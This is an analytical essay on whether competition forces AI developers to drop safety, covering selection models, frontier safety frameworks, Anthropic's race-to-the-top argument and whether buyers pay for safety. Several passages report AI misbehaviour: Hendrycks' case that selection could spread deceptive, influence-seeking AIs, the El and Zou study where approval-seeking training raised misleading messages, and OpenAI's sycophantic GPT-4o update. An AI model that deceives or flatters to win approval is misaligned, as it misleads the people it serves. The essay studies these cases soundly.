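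Determinism is most convincing when applied to a company acting alone. If OpenAI had closed in September 2026, when Anthropic was about seven weeks behind it, AI progress would have been set back by roughly seven weeks. If all the frontier developers had closed, the makers of open-weight models would have needed about four months to reach the same level, and would then have had no better models to learn from. So each developer may be right that stopping alone would achieve little, even if stopping together would achieve much more.

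### How competition selects

In a 2015 article, Allan Dafoe argues that military and economic competition could make technological determinism true. A country that rejects a useful weapon or industry risks being conquered or outgrown by one that adopts it, so the societies that remain tend to use whatever works. Dafoe thinks the scale of analysis matters. A historian who studies one factory over ten years may see many real choices, while someone who compares continents over centuries may see competition cancel out most such choices.

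Japan is one example. Matthijs Maas, who researches AI governance, includes a 250-year firearms ban under the Tokugawa shoguns among the cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Japan faced few foreign threats for most of that period, but within a few decades after American warships arrived in 1853, it had a modern army.

In his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander named the same process after a god to whom people were said to sacrifice their children. He imagines rats arriving on an island with plenty of food. At first they have time to make art. As their numbers grow, food runs short, and the rats that give up art to look for food have more surviving young. Eventually no rat makes art, although none of them wanted that. Alexander lists four things that can hold the process back: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers or voters,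 and coordination.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection can act on AI systems themselves. Companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI may beat those that insist on human approval. The winners will then copy and improve the AIs that perform best. If deception or a drive for influence helps an AI do well, these traits will spread even if no company wants them. Hendrycks doesn't think this outcome is inevitable, and he suggests giving AIs better motives, restricting what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation.

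### How fast a careful company shrinks

Selection can fix an outcome only under certain conditions:

- Companies must differ in how careful they are, and must stay different. If a law makes every developer take the same precautions, those precautions put nobody at a disadvantage.
- Caution must make a large difference to survival or growth.
- The process must have enough time.
- Companies must have little slack, meaning spare money or time that they can spend on something other than winning.

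Suppose a careful company and a careless one start out the same size. The careful company grows by 20 percent a year and its rival by 25 percent. After *t* years, the careful company's share of their combined size is

1 / [1 + (1.25 / 1.20)^*t*]

The table compares this with a more extreme case, in which the careful company grows by 50 percent a year and its rival doubles.

| Years | Careful company's share, growing 20% against 25% | Careful company's share, growing 50% against 100% |
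|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 45% | 19% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 20 | 31% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 11% | Almost nothing |

With the smaller gap, the careful company's share takes about 54 years to fall to 10 percent, far longer than the time since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

Luck also matters when there are only a few companies. Suppose that events such as successful products and failed projects change the two companies' relative size by about 30 percent in a typical year. If the careful company grows 20 percent a year and the other grows 25, the careful company still has about a one in three chance of being larger after ten years.

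Caution doesn't always slow growth, either. A developer that releases every model a month late but improves its models as fast as its rival stays a month behind. It falls further behind only if the lost sales leave it with less money for the next model.

Selection can also work faster than the table suggests. Investors can replace a cautious chief executive long before the company fails, and managers can copy whichever rival is winning. Recursive self-improvement could speed up selection further. If a careless developer grew tenfold each year and a careful one fivefold, the careful developer's share would fall from 50 percent to 11 percent in three years.

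Some developers have far more slack than others. Google can pay for precautions with money from its other businesses, while a company that needs new investors every year has less room for projects that don't help it grow.

Selection favors companies that grow, so it favors careless ones only where carelessness helps them grow. If customers paid enough for reliability that the careful company grew faster, its careless rival would shrink. Defenders of markets rely on this same process when they expect unsafe companies to lose business.

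### Promises that nobody can enforce

Realists start from the fact that no world government exists to make states keep their word. The Greek historian Thucydides describes Athenian envoys telling the small island of Melos that the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must. On this view, a powerful state keeps a treaty only as long as the treaty serves its interests.

Companies differ from states because courts can make them honour contracts and obey laws. But a company can usually rewrite its voluntary safety policy, much as a state can leave a treaty. Realism therefore gives more reason to doubt voluntary pledges than binding law. Governments can also change the law, which gives them power over developers that no customer has.

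The sale of DeepMind to Google shows how a promise can weaken when the balance of power changes. According to one account on the forum LessWrong, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis turned down higher offers because Google agreed to an ethics board, and Google then failed to honour the agreement. Hassabis could walk away until the sale gave Google ownership of the company.

A realist can still trust a promise if breaking it would cost more than it would earn. Suppose a developer could earn $2 billion by dropping a safety pledge. Whether or not the pledge was sincere, the developer would keep it if it expected to lose $3 billion in contracts by dropping it, but not if it expected to lose only $1 billion.

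### Are AI companies trying to maximise power?

Thane Ruthenis, who writes on LessWrong, argued in early 2026 that this is the best way to understand frontier developers. He compares a developer to a monster with a few shallow instincts towards safety. The monster follows them when doing so requires little sacrifice, and suppresses them when they threaten its power or its progress on AI.

Ruthenis thinks many of the staff sincerely want to do good, and that their leaders may too. But he expects a developer to fund safety research only while it takes a small share of resources, and to abandon any safety policy that blocks a highly profitable release. He expects employees to either find reasons to accept this or leave. Similarly, he expects a developer that doesn't maximise power to soon stop being a frontier developer. This last claim is about selection, so it depends on the conditions above.

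One reply accepts most of this but points out that power has several dimensions. Suppose a deal with a cloud company would give a developer 10 units of chips and 5 of political goodwill, a government contract would give it 5 of chips and 10 of goodwill, and a smaller deal would give it 4 of each. A developer that wants power will reject the smaller deal, but it can't choose between the other two on that basis alone. It could choose based on its values or its image of itself. Mathematicians call a ranking that can leave some pairs of options unranked a partial order.

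The reply is weaker if one kind of power can be converted into another. If a unit of chips is worth two units of goodwill, the cloud deal is worth 25 and the government contract 20, so a developer seeking power would choose the cloud deal. In practice nobody knows the exchange rate, and executives often can't tell which option would bring more power. That uncertainty leaves room for other motives when the options are close, but not when the option is a long pause that would make a developer lose money, talent and influence all at once.

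Another commenter thinks that developers can do a lot for safety without such a sacrifice. Capabilities teams hate release delays, but they mind much less if safety researchers take 5 percent of the computing power, which is a small loss for the company and a large gain for the researchers. A critic replied that if safety work never slows a release, the company is just buying good publicity with a small part of its budget. The commenter answered that good research is still worth having, even if the company gets some credit for it.

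They are partly answering different questions. Cheap research may make AI safer, but Ruthenis wants to know whether a developer would accept a serious loss for safety. The only case he could think of was Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. He said he would think better of the company if it lost the partnership at great cost and stayed at the frontier.

Commenters suggested other exceptions. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, although he soon returned. DeepSeek gives away its models, and xAI's Grok reflects some of Elon Musk's whims. The last two have little to do with safety, but they suggest that owners' and managers' wishes can affect what an AI company does.

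Part of Ruthenis's model is hard to test because he expects people inside a company to justify every decision as responsible. He also says some of the government's pressure on Anthropic might be invisible from outside. His claim about costly safety measures is easier to test, since a company that gave up a large, certain profit to prevent harm to outsiders would be evidence against it.

### Technologies that people held back

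If economic and military incentives always win, we should rarely see people give up a technology they could gain a lot from. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects counterexamples, cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. Katja Grace's essay and Maas's lists include similar cases.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates what people gave up in the three cases the project's researchers had investigated by October 2023.

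| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, which would deliberately alter the climate | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups to the experiments it would need |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Political decisions and protest movements that grew from local to national |
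| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives, for Covid-19 | Ethics boards and the rules they work under |

These figures partly answer Drago's complaint, because they put a value on technologies that people didn't pursue. But most of that value would have gone to the public. A drug company that finished its Covid-19 trials sooner would have earned only a small part of the trillions that an earlier end to the pandemic would have been worth. An AI developer keeps much more of what its product earns, so it has a stronger reason to go ahead.

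Human cloning and gene editing look more promising as counterexamples. Grace notes that countries barely pursue them, even without an explicit agreement, although they could make a country more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies. However, AI Impacts lists human genetic engineering only as a plausible case that its researchers haven't investigated. Barnett and colleagues argue that cloning would take decades or even centuries to produce a meaningful advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence. Their objection is reasonable, because a cloned child needs about twenty years to grow up, while a developer can earn money from an AI model on the day it comes out.

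Weapons are a harder test for determinists, since military advantage is supposed to be irresistible. According to Maas's essay, countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a weapon meant to spread radioactive material. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

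Grace acknowledges that some of these weapons may have been less useful than they sound. Power also explains part of the restraint. South Korea and Taiwan ended their nuclear programmes under pressure from the United States, which also helped protect them. Their decisions count against the idea that a powerful technology can't be stopped, but they fit realism well.

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which need further analysis. He thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because they remember the weapons countries built better than the plans they dropped. People may also wrongly assume that a dropped technology could never have worked.

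Someone who searches for restraint may make the opposite mistake and count technologies that failed for ordinary reasons. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in America to a taste for petrol cars, which people saw as more masculine, but weak batteries explain it at least as well. We also couldn't work out from even 160 genuine cases how often restraint succeeds without a count of the tempting technologies that people did build.

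### How AI compares

Several conditions that helped people hold back other technologies are missing or weak in AI. Verfassungsblog names three: long and uncertain development with nothing profitable to sell along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion.

AI developers can sell each model they build on the way to a more powerful one. Several companies in the United States and China compete, so the work would continue if one of them stopped. AI also has so many uses that it has no close substitute, and both businesses and armies want it. In these respects, AI is more like the technologies that Barnett and colleagues call unstoppable than like cloning.

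In other respects, advanced AI looks easier to control than strong encryption, which spread because anyone could copy the software at almost no cost. Training a frontier model depends on chips from a few suppliers, so a government knows which companies to watch. But once a developer publishes an open-weight model, people can copy it as easily as encryption software, so restraint is much easier before release than after.

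The incentive to build AI also depends on what people believe about it. Grace argues that an AI likely to destroy its makers is worth nothing to them, so they have no economic incentive to build it, though they might still do so by mistake. But an executive who thinks the same AI is almost certainly safe will expect an enormous reward from building it. People never disagreed this much about whether cloning would ruin those who used it.

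The closest precedent may be a pause in the 1970s, when biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms stopped some of their own experiments. They resumed under guidelines that prohibited the most worrying experiments. Agreement was easier because they were a small community with little money at stake, but they showed that scientists can slow a valuable technology without giving it up.

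### What follows if power does decide

Even if competition settles what gets built, the result may be bad. Alexander and Hendrycks both believe that selection shapes the outcome, and they fear where it leads. Selection favours whatever grows, so a company that grows by leaving outsiders to pay for its accidents does as well as one that grows by making a better product. Selection could also favour companies that stop serving ordinary people once those people's work is no longer needed.

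Even if full automation is inevitable, that does not justify building it. People can still have reason to prepare for it, just as they have reason to strengthen their houses when an earthquake is certain to come. Barnett and colleagues recognise that they need a separate argument for welcoming full automation, and they say it would bring great wealth, longer lives and medical cures. Those benefits might justify building it.

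Choice also matters more over short periods than over long ones. Even if every advanced society would eventually build very capable AI, it could matter a great deal whether that took five years or twenty, and whether developers learned to control it first. Drago gives the example of renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years until it could compete with fossil fuels on cost. The subsidies changed the order in which technologies became useful without stopping any of them. He similarly wants talented people to develop AI that assists workers before AI that replaces workers becomes too strong to compete with.

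Expectations can also change the outcome, as they do in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. An executive who believes nobody can stop the race has a reason to join it, and joining makes it harder for a rival to slow down.

Finally, the two parts of the slogan apply best to different situations. Intentions matter least when many close rivals compete, because each must keep up or lose its place, but then no single company has much power. A developer far ahead of its rivals would have great power and face little competitive pressure. It could be careful or do almost anything else its leaders wanted, so their intentions would matter a great deal.

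## The case that a careful company can pull its rivals upward

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the good intentions of the company's leaders can make a large difference. If competition selects as strongly as some people think, they should make little difference, because Anthropic and OpenAI are almost level. Amodei agrees that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but believes a careful company can use similar pressures to start a race to the top.

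Amodei explains how a careful company can improve its rivals' practices in the November 2026 essay that contains his five principles for a federal law. The company publishes safety techniques, which other companies can adopt. Its responsible practices attract talented people, and rivals match those practices to compete for them. It also publishes detailed analyses of risk, which help the public oversee the industry. Anthropic's founders hoped to make other developers' models safer in these ways, as well as their own.

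Recruiting is Amodei's main example. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When they accept, he tells them, "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". After a few candidates do this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

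### What recruits can change

Suppose practice X costs a firm 1, and a firm with X takes recruits worth 3 from a rival without it. The table shows each firm's gain or loss compared with a world where neither has X.

| | Firm B adopts X | Firm B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A adopts X** | A loses 1, B loses 1 | A gains 2, B loses 3 |
| **Firm A doesn't** | A loses 3, B gains 2 | No change |

Each firm does better with X whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then ends up 1 worse off than if neither had adopted it, because neither wins recruits from the other. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but here the public benefits when both firms adopt X.

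If X costs 5, neither firm has a reason to adopt it, because recruits worth 3 don't cover the cost. A careful company might adopt it anyway at a loss, but its rivals would gain nothing by following. Recruits can therefore pull rivals towards a cheap practice much more easily than towards a long delay.

Recruits also have to know about X. They can read a published policy, but they can't easily tell whether a company applies it honestly. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, likes the recruiting method but worries that candidates may praise X to show they would fit in at Anthropic. Other companies would then overestimate how much recruits care about it. Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies in his story, so outsiders can't check it.

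### The first safety framework

In a written safety framework, a developer commits to stronger safeguards once its models reach certain levels of capability. These frameworks are easier to trace because companies publish and date each version.

Anthropic (2023) published the first one that September and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, which covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

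Anthropic planned to catch dangerous models early by testing them after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It wanted its tests to trigger a warning at about a sixth of the dangerous level. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the warning would come at 100. If the model passed at 99 units, Anthropic would test it again at 396, still below 600.

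Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if warning signs appeared before stronger safeguards were ready, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic wrote for the British government, describes this commitment as perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy. The company also said it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

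Anthropic had trouble keeping to some details of its policy. Anthropic (2026) reports that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late and hadn't designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. The second version, in October 2024, dropped the fixed margin and lengthened the maximum interval between tests from three months to six, but kept the promise to pause. Anthropic said in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it hoped the policy would be "a prototype for other companies".

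### Who copied it

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of their own. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic adopted its own.

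In its own review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) names only OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having followed within months, and most of the other companies published theirs after the Seoul summit. Amodei therefore exaggerated when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that within a few months "the other companies all followed suit".

Anthropic's example may not have been the main reason other developers adopted similar policies. Its first policy followed an approach that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a research group now called METR, were developing, and governments were already proposing similar rules. Dubach suggests in *Two Anthropics* that the big developers may have arrived at similar frameworks in parallel. But Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's. Anthropic probably supplied a template, and perhaps some urgency, for an idea that was already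 spreading.

Other companies copied the promise to stop, at least in writing. OpenAI's first framework ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. In Seoul, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set. But companies give up little by keeping such a promise until a model comes close to the limit.

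Working safeguards are a better test of imitation because they cost money from the first day. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its level 3 protections for some models. These include classifiers, programs that block requests and answers that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic reports that some other companies have introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. Classifiers use computing power for every check, so companies have copied at least one practice that costs money to run.

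Security was harder. In 2024 Anthropic expected to need 5 to 10 percent of its employees working on security or related tasks to meet the level 3 security standard. It eventually met the standard, but in the same month that it activated the protections, it narrowed them so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defends the change by arguing that few employees could steal a model and that the company's models weren't dangerous enough to justify the extra protection.

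### Exceptions for careless rivals

A developer that keeps its promises while a rival ignores them may lose customers without making the world much safer. Over time, the frameworks increasingly allowed for this possibility.

| Date | Developer | What it may do if a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe |
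| October 2024 | Anthropic | Lower its safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Treat the strongest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it may not follow alone |

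In 2023 Anthropic refused to judge its models by comparison with other companies', to avoid a race to the bottom. It wrote that if rivals' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". A year later it added the broader exception in a footnote, which Williams and Freund call an "escape clause".

OpenAI put its exception in the main announcement of its new framework, and Fortune (2025) reported that it drew criticism. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements", but only after confirming that the risks had changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival.

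The last two conditions are weakest when the rival is most reckless. Suppose a rival's unguarded model creates a 2 percent chance of a major attack, and a second unguarded model would raise it to 2.1 percent. The second developer could argue that an extra 0.1 percentage points isn't meaningful, although its model would have added 2 points if the rival had never released one. A developer also has to do very little to be more protective than a rival with no safeguards.

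Anthropic's escape clause came six months before OpenAI's. The order doesn't prove that OpenAI copied it, but Anthropic wasn't reluctantly following OpenAI.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite removed that pledge. Anthropic now separates the steps it will take regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. In the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

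Anthropic's reason for weakening the promise is the collective action problem in the race models. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it weakened the promise before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

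Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or roughly double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
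- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a similar argument, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise is likely to apply in a close race. The first depends on a clear lead, which Anthropic does not have over OpenAI. The second depends on even the least careful competitor meeting the standard. If each of four competitors independently had an 80 percent chance of meeting it, the chance that all four did would be 41 percent.

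Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own, if it can do so at a similar or lower cost. This makes the race to the top a written rule, but Anthropic "will not necessarily delay" a model to comply.

Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite changed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic would begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Two evenly matched developers who both followed the old rule would keep their strong safeguards, because neither would give the other a reason to lower them. Under the new rule, both could stay at the weaker level, because neither has to move first.

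Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewrite of its policy at first, but came to see it more positively. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic kept its existing protections and added regular risk reports, although it still largely judges its own progress. In April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

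Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open. OpenAI (2026) said three months later that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, which is weak evidence that it hadn't weakened its commitments in response. OpenAI also published a separate framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The law now requires large developers to publish such documents, so this practice no longer depends on rivals choosing to copy Anthropic.

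Copying continued in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as an employee and OpenAI made the same commitment. Mowshowitz praises both companies for letting evaluators in, but says neither has provided the full access it promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

### Does the careful company also speed up the race?

Amodei admits that although a leading company can pull its rivals upward with more force, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz makes this his main objection. He argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, so that it can also lead a race to the top, and that its example encourages rivals to join both races. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's precautions are woefully inadequate.

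Amodei had already responded to the worry about speed in the essay Mowshowitz was reviewing. He writes that Anthropic has made many mistakes but that its record supports the strategy overall. He also writes that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. For example, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic could have released a chatbot before ChatGPT but waited because it didn't want to start a race. He wants the industry to slow down for now, but he opposes stopping AI development entirely because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed this could be done safely.

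Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build such AI safely, or why he expects to notice in time if it can't. He also thinks the United States is far enough ahead of China to manage the risk of slowing down.

Whether Anthropic makes the world safer depends on whether its example reduces risk more than its presence at the frontier adds to it. Suppose the chance of a disaster would be 10 percent if Anthropic didn't exist. If its presence leaves less time for safety research and raises the chance to 12 percent, but its example cuts that by a fifth, the chance falls to 9.6 percent, and Anthropic makes the world slightly safer. If its presence raises the chance to 13 percent instead, the same cut leaves it at 10.4 percent, and the world would be safer without Anthropic. Nobody has measured either effect.

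Amodei notes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, and Mowshowitz uses this against him. Suppose that in the example, a company in second place cuts the risk by only 15 percent, but its slower progress raises the starting risk only to 10.5 percent. The final risk is then about 8.9 percent, lower than the 9.6 percent from leading. Amodei says a company has less influence on its rivals from behind but doesn't estimate how much less, so his argument doesn't show that Anthropic needs to lead.

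## Do buyers and investors pay for safety?

A careful company can stay at the frontier only if its caution earns money or costs little enough to cover from other income. Amodei and the defenders of markets both expect customers to reward caution, but customers may mean different things by safety.

Take a hospital that uses an AI model to summarise patients' records. It may want three things:

- reliability, so that the summaries are accurate;
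- protection of its own data, so that the records don't leak;
- low risk to everyone else, so that the same model doesn't help a stranger break into another organisation's network.

The hospital has good reason to pay for reliability and data protection, but like the buyer in the phishing example, it has little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. So evidence that businesses pay for accurate and private AI doesn't show that they pay to protect strangers.

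### Training AI to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens to language models when developers train them to win customers, voters or followers. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. The training had three steps:

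1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or article.
2. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 people with different biographies. Each gave their thoughts and chose a message.
3. El and Zou trained the model on the message that most of the audience chose. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's thoughts.

El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on new products, candidates and articles, 1,024 of each. They used GPT-4o to flag misleading messages. The table shows the results for the version that included the audience's thoughts.

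| Task | Model | Contests won against the original model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

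Misleading messages became more common in five of the six rows, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, where it won more contests while posting fewer falsehoods. Both models also used more populist language in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often in social media posts.

The sales result is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. El and Zou pair a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. The 14 percent rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and two of those checks flagged the same number before and after training. The summary's election figures also combine results from different models. Qwen's social media posts are better evidence, because the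 number containing false information rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024 after training.

Three extra misleading pitches per thousand could account for at most 0.3 of the 5.9 percentage points Llama gained in sales. A shop could therefore remove the false claims and keep nearly all the extra sales. But the simulated customers gave it no reason to do so, because they saw only the pitches and couldn't discover that a claim was false.

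El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. The simulation had predicted these people's preferences well, but like the simulated audience, they didn't buy anything. In one of the paper's examples, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, which the original description didn't mention. A real customer who received a hard plastic case could return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that real users might punish fabrications in ways their simulated audience could not.

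The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described audience members only by facts such as age, education and income, the trained models still won more contests. Misleading sales pitches and populist language again increased, by 18 and 19 percent on average. But false claims in campaign statements didn't increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The main experiments didn't include a model trained on randomly chosen messages, which would show how much of the harm came from competing for approval and how much from the extra training.

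A shop that buys such a model wants more sales, and the misled shoppers have no part in its deal with the developer. The experiment therefore gives some reason to think that a developer's paying customers can increase the risk to people outside the deal.

However, developers don't have to sell everything customers want. OpenAI's safeguards blocked El and Zou from training GPT-4o mini on election content through the company's service. They found no comparable restriction on training models for sales or social media.

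### The flattering version of GPT-4o

The person a chatbot misleads can also be the customer. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which are scores for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

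Before the release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about the new version:

- Its standard tests, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good.
- A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.
- None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It later called this the wrong decision.

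OpenAI reversed the release quickly. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. It monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and promised to block future releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if users liked the model in trials.

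Customer approval helped cause this failure. People judged single answers, but flattery can cause harm much later. Someone who asks whether to quit their job may enjoy an enthusiastic yes and learn months later that it was bad advice. User feedback also helped OpenAI notice the problem, which fits the argument that markets correct visible faults. But OpenAI didn't mention losing customers in its account, so the episode doesn't show that people would have left a flattering chatbot.

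Anthropic has a similar reason to please individuals. In its prospectus, the company calls them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because people who like Claude often persuade their employers to buy it. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* points out that the company also admits nobody fully understands how regular use affects mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour.

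### What businesses look for

In 2025 Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its goal of building safe AI. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he argued that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that the world needs such models to avoid disaster.

The two aims overlap. An AI agent that ignores instructions could delete its owner's files or attack somebody else's network, and better control would help prevent both. But a model that perfectly obeys its customers would also help one of them commit fraud. To protect the victims, the developer must make the model refuse some requests. Honest customers gain little from these refusals, and they may lose if the model also refuses harmless requests by mistake.

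Surveys of business buyers mostly cover problems that affect the buyers themselves. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites surveys in which companies adopting generative AI report persistent difficulties with reliability and security. These complaints suggest that buyers would value improvements, but they don't show how much buyers would pay for them. Businesses were adopting AI faster despite these problems.

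Cost has had a clearer effect. The research firm Forrester reports in *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* that some organisations have cut back on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because heavy use is expensive. Forrester expects Anthropic to prioritise lower costs over new capabilities for a while.

### What Anthropic told investors about its business

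A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a prospectus describing its business and risks. Anthropic filed its prospectus, which includes 93 pages of risks, on 26 October 2026. The finance professor Jay Ritter observes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public often list a great many risks. A warning in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence that the company expects the problem to happen.

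According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warns that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and financial results. The company also warns that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar precautions.

A good safety record may not protect Anthropic from other companies' mistakes. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic as writing that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. This gives each developer a reason to want its rivals to be careful. But a developer that pays for a precaution gets only part of the benefit, as with the shared hazard in Gan's scenario.

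Anthropic depends heavily on having a strong new model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) identifies recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan. He says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also thinks the prospectus plays down both the dangers of AI and how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and may stop spending "at any time and for any reason", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. Five customers provided about a quarter of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Its largest cloud partners also sell competing models and could favour their own.

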